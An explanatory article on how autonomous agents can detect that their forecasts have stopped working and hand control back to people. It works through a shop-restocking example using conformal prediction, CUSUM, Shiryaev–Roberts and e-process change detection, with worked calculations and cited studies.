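# How autonomous agents can detect that their forecasts have stopped working and hand back control

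## What it means for an agent's forecasts to stop working

An autonomous agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, while people check on it far less often than it acts. Many agents base their decisions on forecasts. For example, a trading program buys because its model predicts a rise in price, and a stock-control program orders goods because its model predicts sales. These models learn from past data, and their forecasts stay reliable as long as outcomes follow roughly the same patterns as before. When those patterns change, the agent may keep forecasting and acting, and losses continue until a person or a monitoring rule detects the failure and control is transferred. This transfer, called handback, gives control to a person or to a safe fallback such as a fixed rule.

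### Forecast, order, sale, score

Suppose an agent restocks one product in a shop. Each Monday it forecasts the week's demand, say 100 units, and orders enough to bring the stock up to 120. On Sunday it compares demand with the forecast and records the error. Normally, 90% of its forecasts fall within a tolerance of 20 units.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems of this kind. It calculates profit as the margin on each unit sold, minus a holding cost on each unit left over. Suppose the margin is $4 and the holding cost is $1 a week. With demand at 100, the shop sells 100 units, keeps 20 and makes $380. If demand drops to 50, it makes $130 and starts the next week with 70 units it may not need. If demand doubles to 200, it sells all 120 units and makes $480. Profit rose in this last case even though the forecast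 missed by 100 units, and a correct forecast, with the usual 20 units to spare, would have earned $780. Profit is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecasts still work, so the agent has to score the forecasts themselves.

The loop can fail without any part of it breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that models a system as a controller, the process it steers, and the actuators and sensors between them. It lists, as one cause of lost control, a control rule that becomes inadequate because the process has changed. When that happens, the forecasting model can run exactly as built, the orders can go out on time, and the till can count correctly, but the shop can still end up with the wrong stock.

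The same bad forecast does less harm in a system that only advises. A buyer who sees an empty shelf will probably order more than the 100 units the system recommends. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. The reordering agent is designed to order every Monday, so it can repeat its error each week.

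Baek and colleagues have some evidence on this from a classroom game with 69 participants. When a language model recommended each order and the participant made the final decision, the average score was 0.534, on a scale where 1 means meeting all demand with nothing left over. When the model ordered on its own and the participant could offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464. The game used only three products, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models or a better way for people to give guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap.

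### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The reordering model forecasts demand from the price, the season and whether a promotion is running, so the shift can be in these inputs or in how demand depends on them.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same. Suppose the marketing department used to run a promotion one week in ten and now runs one every other week, and each promotion still lifts sales by the same amount. The new schedule can still ruin the forecasts. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe prediction sets that always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, so they are right 90% of the time overall. Similarly,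 if the agent's misses had all fallen in promotion weeks, its coverage (the share of its intervals that contain the outcome) would drop from 90% to 50% under the new schedule.

Concept shift means that the link between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a rival shop opens across the street and demand halves, even though price, season and promotions look the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that a monitor can detect a change in inputs without waiting for outcomes, but can typically detect a change in the link only once outcomes are in. The promotion calendar would show a change in promotions before any sales, but the rival's effect would appear only in the sales data.

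A regime change is a lasting change in how the environment produces outcomes, which makes old data misleading. The shop has had a regime change if the rival stays, and its three years of careful sales records now skew every forecast. But if the rival is a market stall that leaves after a fortnight, demand recovers and the old records are still the best basis for forecasts.

Not every shift calls for a reaction, either. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. An influx of young adults is a harmless covariate shift, because the training data contain plenty of them and their risk is easier to predict. A covariate shift toward patients much older than those in the training data is dangerous. A new microbe that hits children especially hard is a concept shift, and it can't be detected from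 patients' ages because those don't change.

In all these cases, the shop cares about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent that attaches 90% to its intervals is calibrated if nine in ten of them contain the demand that follows. A common measure of miscalibration groups forecasts by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure as one of its warning signals. Suppose an agent made 50 forecasts. It gave 40 of them 90% confidence, and 34 of those (85%) came true. It gave the other ten 60%, and six came true. The gaps are 5 points and zero, so the weighted average is 4 points. If that average rises well above its usual level, conditions may have changed, or the rise may be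 due to chance.

### Bad luck and a failed forecast

A forecaster that is right 90% of the time is wrong about one week in ten, so a single miss is very weak evidence that it has stopped working. If misses are independent, an agent that is still 90% accurate has a 65% chance of at least one miss in ten weeks, 26% of two or more, 7% of three or more, and 1.3% of four or more. If the shop suspects the model after four misses in ten weeks, and coverage has fallen to 50%, the rule has an 83% chance of raising an alarm over the next ten weeks. If coverage has fallen only to 80%, the chance is 12%. Large failures can be distinguished from bad luck fairly quickly, but mild ones can go undetected for a long time, so detection delay, the number of forecasts between a change and the alarm, needs separate treatment.

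Counting misses also ignores their size. In one of Baek and colleagues' test runs, demand varied randomly around a fixed mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 25. Demand was 122, then 121, then 145. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the language model running that agent, recorded a regime shift and forecast 145 to 150 for the following period. Demand then came in at 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. In another run, the mean did jump, from 100 to 200. The first figure after the jump was 273, when nothing before it had exceeded 137. The model treated this as a possible outlier and raised its forecast to about 220 only after demand of 170 the next period. With a forecast of 100 and a tolerance of 20, both 145 and 273 count as one miss, yet 273 was far better evidence that the mean had changed. Waiting one more period to be surer was sensible, and doing the same in the first run would have prevented the mistake.

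### Where the tolerance comes from

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, can justify the 20-unit tolerance. It turns a model's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the next outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is very bad, though the intervals will then be wide. The simplest version, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), fits the model on some of the data, measures its errors on data not used for fitting, sorts those errors, and uses one of the largest as the margin around the next forecast.

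Suppose the model stays fixed for ten weeks and misses demand by these amounts, ignoring direction and sorted from small to large:

2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16, 20

For 90% coverage from n past errors, the rule is to rank them from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With ten errors, 9.9 rounds up to the tenth, which is 20, so a forecast of 100 gets the interval from 80 to 120. The rule uses n + 1 because next week's error joins the ten past ones to make eleven. If nothing distinguishes next week from the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from first to eleventh, so it exceeds all ten past errors with probability 1/11. A margin of 20 therefore covers the next outcome with probability 10/11, about 91%. Using the ninth error, 16, would lower that to 9/11, about 82%, even though nine of the ten past errors are no larger than 16.

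The rule needs at least nine past errors to produce a finite interval with a 90% guarantee. With only eight, the rule would use the ninth-smallest error, which does not exist, so the only interval with that guarantee is infinite.

Even ten errors give an unreliable result, because the 91% is an average over all the sets of ten weeks the agent might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for a single set. For ten errors, it implies about a 35% chance that true coverage is below 90% and an 11% chance that it is below 80%. With 1,000 errors, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, but a shop that reorders weekly would need about nineteen years to collect that many for one product.

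This reasoning assumes that nothing distinguishes next week from the past ones. The technical name for this assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the eleven weeks is equally probable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states that exchangeability makes every rank equally likely. A regime change violates this assumption. After the rival opens, the newest error is very likely to be the largest of the eleven, so the 1/11 probability is no longer justified.

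*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on records of electricity use in Australia, standard conformal intervals with a 90% target covered far less than 90% of outcomes over a substantial stretch of time. The paper also proves a limit on how much coverage can be lost. Each of the n past weeks is swapped in turn with the newest one, and each swap is scored by how easily the swapped sequence can be told from the original, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (always). The lost coverage cannot exceed the sum of these scores divided by n + 1. Under slow drift, this limit can be small enough to be useful. If the newest week breaks sharply from the ten before it, every swap is obvious, so all ten scores are near 1 and the limit is about 10/11, which is more than the 90% there was to lose. The theorem then guarantees no coverage, but the agent still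 reports an interval of 80 to 120 and labels it 90%.

### After the change

Noticing that its forecasts have stopped working is only the first of an agent's four tasks. Lamaakal and colleagues complain that monitoring often ends at an alarm, which leaves open whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it, go back to an earlier version or do nothing.

The shop has to detect when the misses exceed what luck would produce, then decide whether the agent should place this Monday's order or abstain. If the agent should stop, someone or something else has to take over the ordering, and a human buyer would need to know what is in stock and what is already on its way. The shop also needs a rule for letting the agent resume. If the old errors no longer count, the agent has to wait for at least nine outcomes from the new regime, because conformal prediction can't give a finite interval with a 90% guarantee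 from fewer. With weekly orders, that takes about two months, during which the agent can keep forecasting without ordering.

The controller that Lamaakal and colleagues propose uses one number to link the tasks. It computes the error rate in a random sample of recent outcomes, adds a margin to account for the sample's limited size, and lets the model operate normally only if the total stays under a set limit. Suppose 12% of the sampled forecasts were wrong, the margin is 10 percentage points and the limit is 20%. The controller switches to its fallback because the total is 22%, even though the observed error rate is below the limit. The agent therefore keeps control only while there is enough evidence that its forecasts are working. This is the right default when a wrong action would do serious harm, but when outcomes are scarce, the margin is wide and the agent can lose control even if its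 forecasts are still good.

### Three obstacles

The feedback delay is the wait between a forecast and its outcome. In one of Baek and colleagues' settings, every order takes four periods to arrive, so the agent has to forecast four periods ahead and cannot score that forecast until those periods have passed. When demand changes, four orders sized for the old demand are already in transit, and the agent would have to accept them even if it noticed the change at once.

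The agent's actions also change the data that would reveal its forecasting errors. Baek and colleagues assume that the agent learns the true demand even when the shelf is empty, but a real till records only sales. If demand doubles to 200 while the shop holds 120 units, the till records 120, the agent calculates an error of 20, and the forecast counts as within tolerance. An agent that stocks to the top of its own forecast interval can never record demand above that interval. A forecast that is too high can also appear correct if the agent orders too much, the manager discounts the surplus, and sales rise to meet the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on this effect, called performative prediction, in which predictions and the actions people take on them change the data that follow.

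*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of monitoring such systems in simulation. Some used data as it arrived and some used data from deliberate interventions, and the six did not perform equally well. For the shop, an intervention could mean overstocking in a few randomly chosen weeks, which costs $1 for each unsold unit and shows actual demand.

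False alarms also cost money, because each one takes an order away from a working agent and gives it to a buyer who has other things to do. For one product with a healthy forecast, the rule of four misses in ten weeks has a 1.3% chance of a false alarm. A retailer that applies it to 10,000 such products gets about 130 false alarms every ten weeks. Requiring five misses reduces that to about 16, but if coverage falls to 50%, the chance of detecting it within ten weeks drops from 83% to 62%.

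## How long detection takes and how much is lost meanwhile

The rule of four misses in ten weeks uses only the last ten weeks of outcomes, so it can fail to detect a small rise in misses that would be obvious over several years. Sequential change detection keeps older evidence in a running score, which it updates after every outcome, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets losses continue for longer after a real change.

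Change detection grew out of factory quality control. The charts that Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s and 1930s raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) points out that this rule can be very slow to catch small changes because it uses only the latest measurement.

### How the score works

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the reordering agent's miss rate has risen from its usual 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. For a miss this is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and for a hit it is 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. If outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply, so two misses and a hit are 3 × 3 × 0.78 ≈ 7 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. It is easier to add the ratios' natural logarithms, so each miss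 adds 1.10 to the total and each hit subtracts 0.25.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of these logarithms and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. For the outcomes miss, hit, hit, miss, miss, hit, the successive totals are 1.10, 0.85, 0.60, 1.69, 2.79 and 2.54. Without the resets, the total would average about −12 after 100 forecasts at the old rate, and the misses after a change would first have to bring it back up to zero.

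Setting the threshold to the natural logarithm of the desired average run length, which is the average number of forecasts between false alarms, guarantees an average at least that long. For an average of 10,000 forecasts, the threshold is 9.21. A detection statistic starting at zero would cross it after nine misses in a row, or after a longer stretch that included some hits.

CUSUM in effect picks the starting week that makes a change look most likely, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting week. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) traces the procedure to work by Albert Shiryaev in 1961 and S. W. Roberts in 1966. To update the sum, the monitor adds 1 and multiplies by the latest ratio. The same six outcomes give 3, 3.1, 3.2, 12.6, 40.8 and 32.5. If nothing has changed, the ratio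 is 3 10% of the time and 0.78 90% of the time. Its average is exactly 1, so the expected sum grows by 1 per forecast. A threshold of 10,000 on this sum therefore gives an average run length of at least 10,000 forecasts.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that CUSUM has the shorter delay when the change comes early in the monitoring, and Shiryaev–Roberts when it comes late. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that, for a given minimum run length, Shiryaev–Roberts has the smallest sum of delays over all possible change times. This favors it for an agent that may run for years before anything changes.

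### Lorden's bound

The statistician Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such monitor can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, fixed a minimum average run length and judged each procedure by its average delay in the worst case, where the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful earlier outcomes. For CUSUM, this is a change that arrives while the score is at zero. He proved that for long run lengths no procedure can do better than about

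detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

and that CUSUM attains this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at any run length, if the threshold gives exactly that run length.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old error distributions, which is the average log likelihood ratio per forecast once the change has happened. If the miss rate goes from p to q,

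D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The delay, in forecasts, is the logarithm of the run length divided by D, because the score has to rise by that logarithm and rises by D per forecast on average.

If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, D is 0.154 and the delay is 9.21/0.154, or about 60 forecasts. The agent misses 18 of those 60 instead of 6, so the excess loss is 12 misses. If the rate rises to 15%, D is 0.0122, the delay is about 750 forecasts, and the excess loss is 5% of that, or about 38 misses.

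For one product with weekly orders, collecting the outcomes of 60 forecasts takes more than a year, and collecting 750 takes over fourteen years. A retailer that forecasts 100 products a week would collect 60 outcomes in the first week, but pooling them only helps if the change affects all of those products.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out a constant. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the run length, at the predicted slope of 1/D. The threshold of 9.21 is also higher than necessary. One tuned by simulation to give a run length of exactly 10,000 would be lower and raise the alarm sooner.

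The delay also varies a lot around its average. In the 30% case its standard deviation is about 31 forecasts, so a delay of 90 would not be unusual. If the shop can survive 80 bad forecasts but not 100, the chance of a very long delay matters more than the average. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) presents a version of CUSUM designed to minimize the delay limit that the detector exceeds only with a small, preset probability.

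### Why a smaller change can cost more

The table uses an average run length of 10,000 and assumes that each monitor is designed for the change it faces. The last column is for outcomes that arrive 100 forecasts late.

| Miss rate after the change | Detection delay (forecasts) | Extra misses, no lag | Extra misses, lag of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 753 | 38 | 43 |
| 20% | 207 | 21 | 31 |
| 30% | 60 | 12 | 32 |
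| 50% | 18 | 7 | 47 |

Without a lag, smaller changes cause more extra misses before they are detected. If the miss rate rises by a small amount d, D is roughly d²/(2p(1 − p)). D depends on the square of d because a smaller d produces fewer extra misses and makes each miss weaker evidence that the rate has changed. The delay therefore grows as 1/d². Each forecast adds d extra misses on average, so the total grows as d × 1/d² = 1/d, and halving d roughly doubles it. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) gives the matching result for a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. If the shift is Δ standard deviations, D is Δ²/2, and the delay is about twice the threshold divided by Δ².

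The smaller change does this much damage only if it lasts long enough. The rise to 15% causes only 3 extra misses in the first 60 forecasts and takes 240 forecasts to cause 12. If the shop drops the product before then, the rise to 30% will have caused more extra misses.

Detecting a small change late sometimes causes no loss. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) studies programs that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Its upper limit on the loss from late detection also scales inversely with the size of the change, but there is no such loss if the change is too small to alter which option is best. For example, if demand slips from 100 to 98 and the supplier sells only in boxes of 20, the right order probably stays the same.

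The result also depends on how the loss grows with the error. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, use squared error, which they argue reasonably approximates a ride-hailing company's losses when it misjudges demand slightly. The loss per period is then d², which cancels the 1/d² in the delay, so the total loss before the alarm is about the same for small and large changes. They conclude that trying to detect every change is neither necessary nor desirable.

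Larger changes can also cause larger losses. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) simulated four changes of different sizes, with payoffs that occasionally took extreme values. The program detected the larger changes sooner but lost more on them in total. This can happen when the loss per period grows faster than the delay shrinks.

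### Waiting for outcomes

Lorden's formula counts only forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a company makes 100 forecasts a day and learns the outcomes a day later, the agent makes another 100 forecasts before it has the evidence to detect the change. This adds 100 × 0.2 = 20 extra misses when the miss rate rises to 30%, and 100 × 0.05 = 5 when it rises to 15%, bringing the totals to 32 and 43. With a lag of more than about 170 forecasts, the rise to 30% causes more extra misses in total than the rise to 15%, because it adds more misses per forecast throughout the wait.

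A better detection rule can't recover the time spent waiting for outcomes. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) analyzes a sensor whose readings all arrive in order but late, and it counts the worst-case detection delay from the moment of the change. Counted that way, a monitor that needs only one outcome is still slow if that outcome takes a month to arrive.

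### Rare, very large losses

The discussion so far has assumed that every miss causes the same loss. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026), which studies controllers that retune themselves after a change, bounds the loss before each alarm by the longest delay times the largest possible loss in one step. If the loss in one step has no upper limit, a short delay doesn't guarantee a small total loss.

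Suppose that after the change, one forecast in 100 leads to a loss as large as 1,000 ordinary misses, for example because the agent buys a truckload of a product just before a safety recall. Over 60 forecasts, the chance of at least one such loss is 45%. The expected loss from these disasters equals 600 ordinary misses, compared with only 12 expected ordinary misses. Even if the monitor raised an alarm after 10 forecasts, the chance of a disaster before the alarm would be almost 10%. A monitor that relies on outcomes can't prevent a disaster on the first forecast after the change, because it has no evidence yet. Some loss distributions have such heavy tails that they have no finite average, and then the expected loss before the alarm isn't finite either.

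*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings because rare conditions can account for most of the total loss. One of its examples is a recall of Waymo's driverless cars, disclosed in December 2025, over a software problem that could make them pass stopped school buses.

Losses can also compound. Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty for this case in which each period of delay adds more than the one before by a constant factor. If that factor is 1.02, a delay of 60 forecasts counts as 114 and a delay of 120 counts as 488. The best procedure for this penalty is a CUSUM that adds a small constant to the score after every forecast, about 0.02 in this example. Hits then lower the score a little less, and the threshold has to be higher to keep the same run length.

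### What the shop can change

If every miss costs the same, the excess loss is roughly the cost per miss, times the rise in the miss rate, times the sum of the detection delay and the feedback delay. The shop can't control how much its market changes, but it has some control over the cost per miss and the two delays.

An agent can reduce the stake before it is sure that its forecasts have stopped working. Suppose it hands half of the products to a human buyer when the CUSUM score reaches 4.6, half the usual threshold. In the 30% case this happens after about 30 forecasts, and the excess loss falls from 12 misses to about 9. The shop also gets false early warnings, but on average no more than one per 100 forecasts. Dai and colleagues recommend graded responses like this, in which the first alarm limits what the agent may do and only persistent trouble requires human approval.

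Limits on exposure help most against rare disasters, because they apply from the first forecast after the change. If a cap on order size reduces the worst loss from 1,000 misses to 100, the expected loss in the recall example falls from 600 to 60 with the same monitor. A limit on total losses, like those trading firms use, can also stop an agent without an estimate of its miss rate.

Getting outcomes sooner reduces the number of extra misses in proportion to the time saved. Cutting the lag from 100 forecasts to 20 avoids 16 extra misses in the 30% case and 4 in the 15% case.

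The shop can also get more evidence from each outcome by scoring the size and direction of the error instead of counting misses. Suppose errors are normally distributed and 90% fall within ±20 units, which implies a standard deviation of about 12. If average demand falls by 12 units, the miss rate rises from 10% to 26%. Detecting the drop takes about 85 forecasts if the monitor counts misses, but about 18 if it uses the size and direction of each error.

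Shortening the delay means accepting many more false alarms, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. In the 30% case, run lengths of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 give delays of about 30, 60 and 90 forecasts, so halving the delay from 60 to 30 means 100 times as many false alarms.

How many to accept depends on what they cost. Suppose a false alarm costs $200, a change to 30% comes once in 1,000 forecasts, and each forecast between the change and the alarm costs an extra $10. The expected cost per forecast is then

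$200/(run length) + 0.001 × $10 × ln(run length)/0.154

This cost is lowest, at 59 cents, when the run length is about 3,100. It rises to 62 cents at 10,000 and to $1.04 at 300. In this example, a threshold that is somewhat too high costs much less than one that is far too low. Dai and colleagues would also count the workload of the people who review the alarms, which matters if the reviewers can handle only a few a week.

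A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. One that raises a false alarm on the first forecast half of the time, and otherwise runs for 20,000 forecasts, has an average run length of about 10,000. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) warns about this problem and gives detectors that also guarantee that the chance of a false alarm within the first m forecasts is at most m divided by the average run length. With an average run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 forecasts is at most 5%.

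### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the shop knows both miss rates and that the errors are independent. Slightly underestimating the old rate can cause many more false alarms. If the agent normally misses 12% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, the run length that the CUSUM threshold of 9.21 guarantees drops from 10,000 to about 825. A shop that estimated its miss rate from a few dozen weeks of data could easily be wrong by that much.

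A CUSUM designed for the wrong new miss rate can be slow to detect a change. If it is designed for a rise to 30%, its score climbs on average only when the actual miss rate is above about 19%. At 15% the score tends to fall back to zero, and only an unlucky run of misses raises the alarm. The shop can instead run one Shiryaev–Roberts sum for a rise to 15% and another for a rise to 30%, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 10,000. The run-length guarantee still holds, and the delay grows only from about 60 to 64 forecasts for a rise to 30% and from about 750 to 810 for a rise to 15%. Lorden's solution takes the highest score over a range of possible changes, and for many common distributions it reaches the same limit as a test designed for the actual new distribution.

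With more complicated data, the loss can be much larger. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tests ways to detect the point in a text at which a language model starts making things up. At an average run length of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Lorden's formula gave a delay of 1.3 tokens, but a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed signals took 41. Monitors that learned their score from data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. The 1.3 is uncertain because Itkin calculated D with the same normal model that performed badly in the CUSUM.

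Some detectors don't need to know either distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that older detectors of this kind, based on conformal prediction, can have delays that grow with the square root of the run length. Their own detectors use e-processes (running measures of evidence that a monitor can check at any time). The delays of these detectors grow with the logarithm of the run length and match Lorden's formula in the limit. The difference matters when false alarms have to be rare, because increasing the run length from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies its square root by 10 but its logarithm by only 1.5.

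Dependent errors make a monitor count the same evidence several times. Suppose the shop tracks ten umbrella products and one rainy day makes all ten forecasts miss. The ten misses add 11 to the CUSUM score, which is enough to raise an alarm after a single day. If the shop knows how the errors depend on each other, it can calculate each outcome's probability given the earlier ones and use those probabilities in the likelihood ratio. The second to tenth misses would then add very little. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky set out a general model for dependent data.

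Gafni and colleagues show that when a monitor estimates normal conditions from past data, an undetected change contaminates that estimate and makes the next change harder to detect. Suppose the miss rate rises slowly from 10% to 15% without being detected, and the monitor comes to treat 15% as normal. Detecting a further rise to 20% then takes about 1,020 forecasts, compared with about 210 if the monitor still used 10% as its baseline.

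## Testing forecasts against outcomes as they arrive

A CUSUM monitor with an average run length of 10,000 forecasts will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the forecasts stay good forever. That is acceptable if a false alarm costs the shop $200, but less acceptable if every alarm stops a system that takes weeks to restart. The owner of such a system may want to limit the probability that a false alarm ever happens. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no monitor can combine such a limit with a finite average run length. If there is any chance that the monitor never raises a false alarm, its average run length is infinite.

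### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone fixes the number of outcomes in advance and tests once. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) calculates that ten independent tests at this level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) considers someone who checks a model every day for a year. If each check used only that day's data, the chance of getting through the year without a false alarm would be less than one in 100 million.

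Testing all the data so far, instead of only the newest batch, slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Suppose the shop recalculates the miss rate since launch every week and raises an alarm if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 10%. Under the usual normal approximation, a forecaster that still misses 10% of the time has about a 19% chance of triggering an alarm within ten checks and about a 32% chance within fifty. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that this chance approaches 100% as the checks continue. The gap between the observed and true miss rates shrinks over time, but measured in standard errors it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, so a stricter threshold only delays the false alarm.

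### Betting against the forecaster

An e-process avoids this problem by turning the test into a series of bets. A hypothetical bettor starts with $1 and bets on each outcome before it arrives, at odds that are fair if the agent's stated probabilities are right. When the agent gives a 90% chance of a hit, a $1 bet pays $10 if it was on a miss and the forecast misses, or $1.11 if it was on a hit and the forecast hits.

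Suppose the bettor suspects that the miss rate is 30%. Each week she puts 30% of her money on a miss and 70% on a hit. A miss multiplies her money by 0.3 × 10 = 3, and a hit multiplies it by 0.7 × 1.11, about 0.78. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. They average 1 if the agent still misses 10% of the time, so she can't expect to gain. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, her money tends to grow.

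Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, which means it is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The running total of her money is an e-process, which means that under the same hypothesis its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, as long as her decision to stop doesn't depend on future outcomes.

Suppose the next 13 weeks bring hit, miss, hit, miss, miss, hit, hit, miss, hit, miss, hit, hit, miss. Her money, in dollars, goes as follows:

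| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | hit | miss | hit | miss | miss | hit | hit | miss | hit | miss | hit | hit | miss |
| Money | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 5.44 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 125.5 |

She passes $100 in week 13, after six misses. Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, an e-process has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if the hypothesis is true. The shop can therefore raise an alarm at $100 and have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

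To prove this, suppose the bettor plans to stop as soon as she has $100, or after n forecasts if she hasn't reached it by then. No stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable, so her expected money when she stops is at most $1. She has at least $100 if she reached the target and at least zero otherwise, because she bets only money she has. Her expected money is therefore at least $100 times the probability of reaching the target. Since her expected money is also at most $1, that probability is at most 1/100. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it also holds if she never gives up.

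The proof still holds if the bettor changes her bet each week based on past outcomes, as long as she decides before the next outcome arrives. CUSUM breaks the rules of this game because its resets to zero top her up to a dollar whenever she has less. CUSUM can therefore guarantee a run length but can't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

But without resets, she loses money while the forecasts are good. If the miss rate rises to 30% at the start, she needs about 30 forecasts on average to turn $1 into $100. If it rises after 1,000 good forecasts, she will have almost nothing left and will need about 790 more forecasts to reach $100.

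To fix this, Farran divides the dollar among all possible starting dates. The share for forecast k is 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars, so half a dollar starts at the first forecast, a sixth at the second and a twelfth at the third, and the shares add up to exactly one dollar. The total is still an e-process. The share that starts at forecast 1,001 is a millionth of a dollar, but it has lost nothing before then, and it takes about 120 forecasts to reach $100.

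### Where the outcome fell in the forecast

Counting misses uses only part of the information in a demand forecast. If the agent forecasts a full probability distribution, the monitor can record the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and 90% of its probability within 20 of the mean. Demand of 100 gives a PIT of 0.5, demand of 112 gives 0.84 and demand of 95 gives 0.34.

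If the forecasts are calibrated, PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster at both ends if the forecast distributions are too narrow, in the middle if they are too wide, and on one side if the forecasts are biased. If average demand falls by 12 units, 74% of outcomes still lie within tolerance, but 84% of the PITs fall below 0.5.

Farran's PITMonitor uses bets to test whether the distribution of PITs has changed, not whether they are evenly spread, so a model that has always been slightly biased doesn't set it off. After each outcome, it ranks the newest PIT among all PITs so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If the distribution hasn't changed, these numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The monitor divides the range into 100 bins and bets more on the bins where earlier numbers landed most often. Each bin starts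 with a count of one, so after 100 outcomes the counts add up to 200. A bin where three numbers have landed then has a count of four, and if the next number lands there, the bet returns 100 × 4/200 = 2 times the stake. With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 forecasts before a change and 2,500 after it. For all three kinds of change, it detected the change in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm in 3.8%. These add up to 100%, so it detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The average delay was 77 forecasts for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one.

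ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent data with earlier data in a window of varying length, did better on every measure. It detected 99.1% of the changes, raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and needed 27 forecasts in both cases. However, it limits the chance of a false alarm only within each window, so an agent that runs for years could have a much higher chance of a false alarm than the 0.9% found in streams of 2,500 forecasts. Four other detectors, which Farran ran on default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

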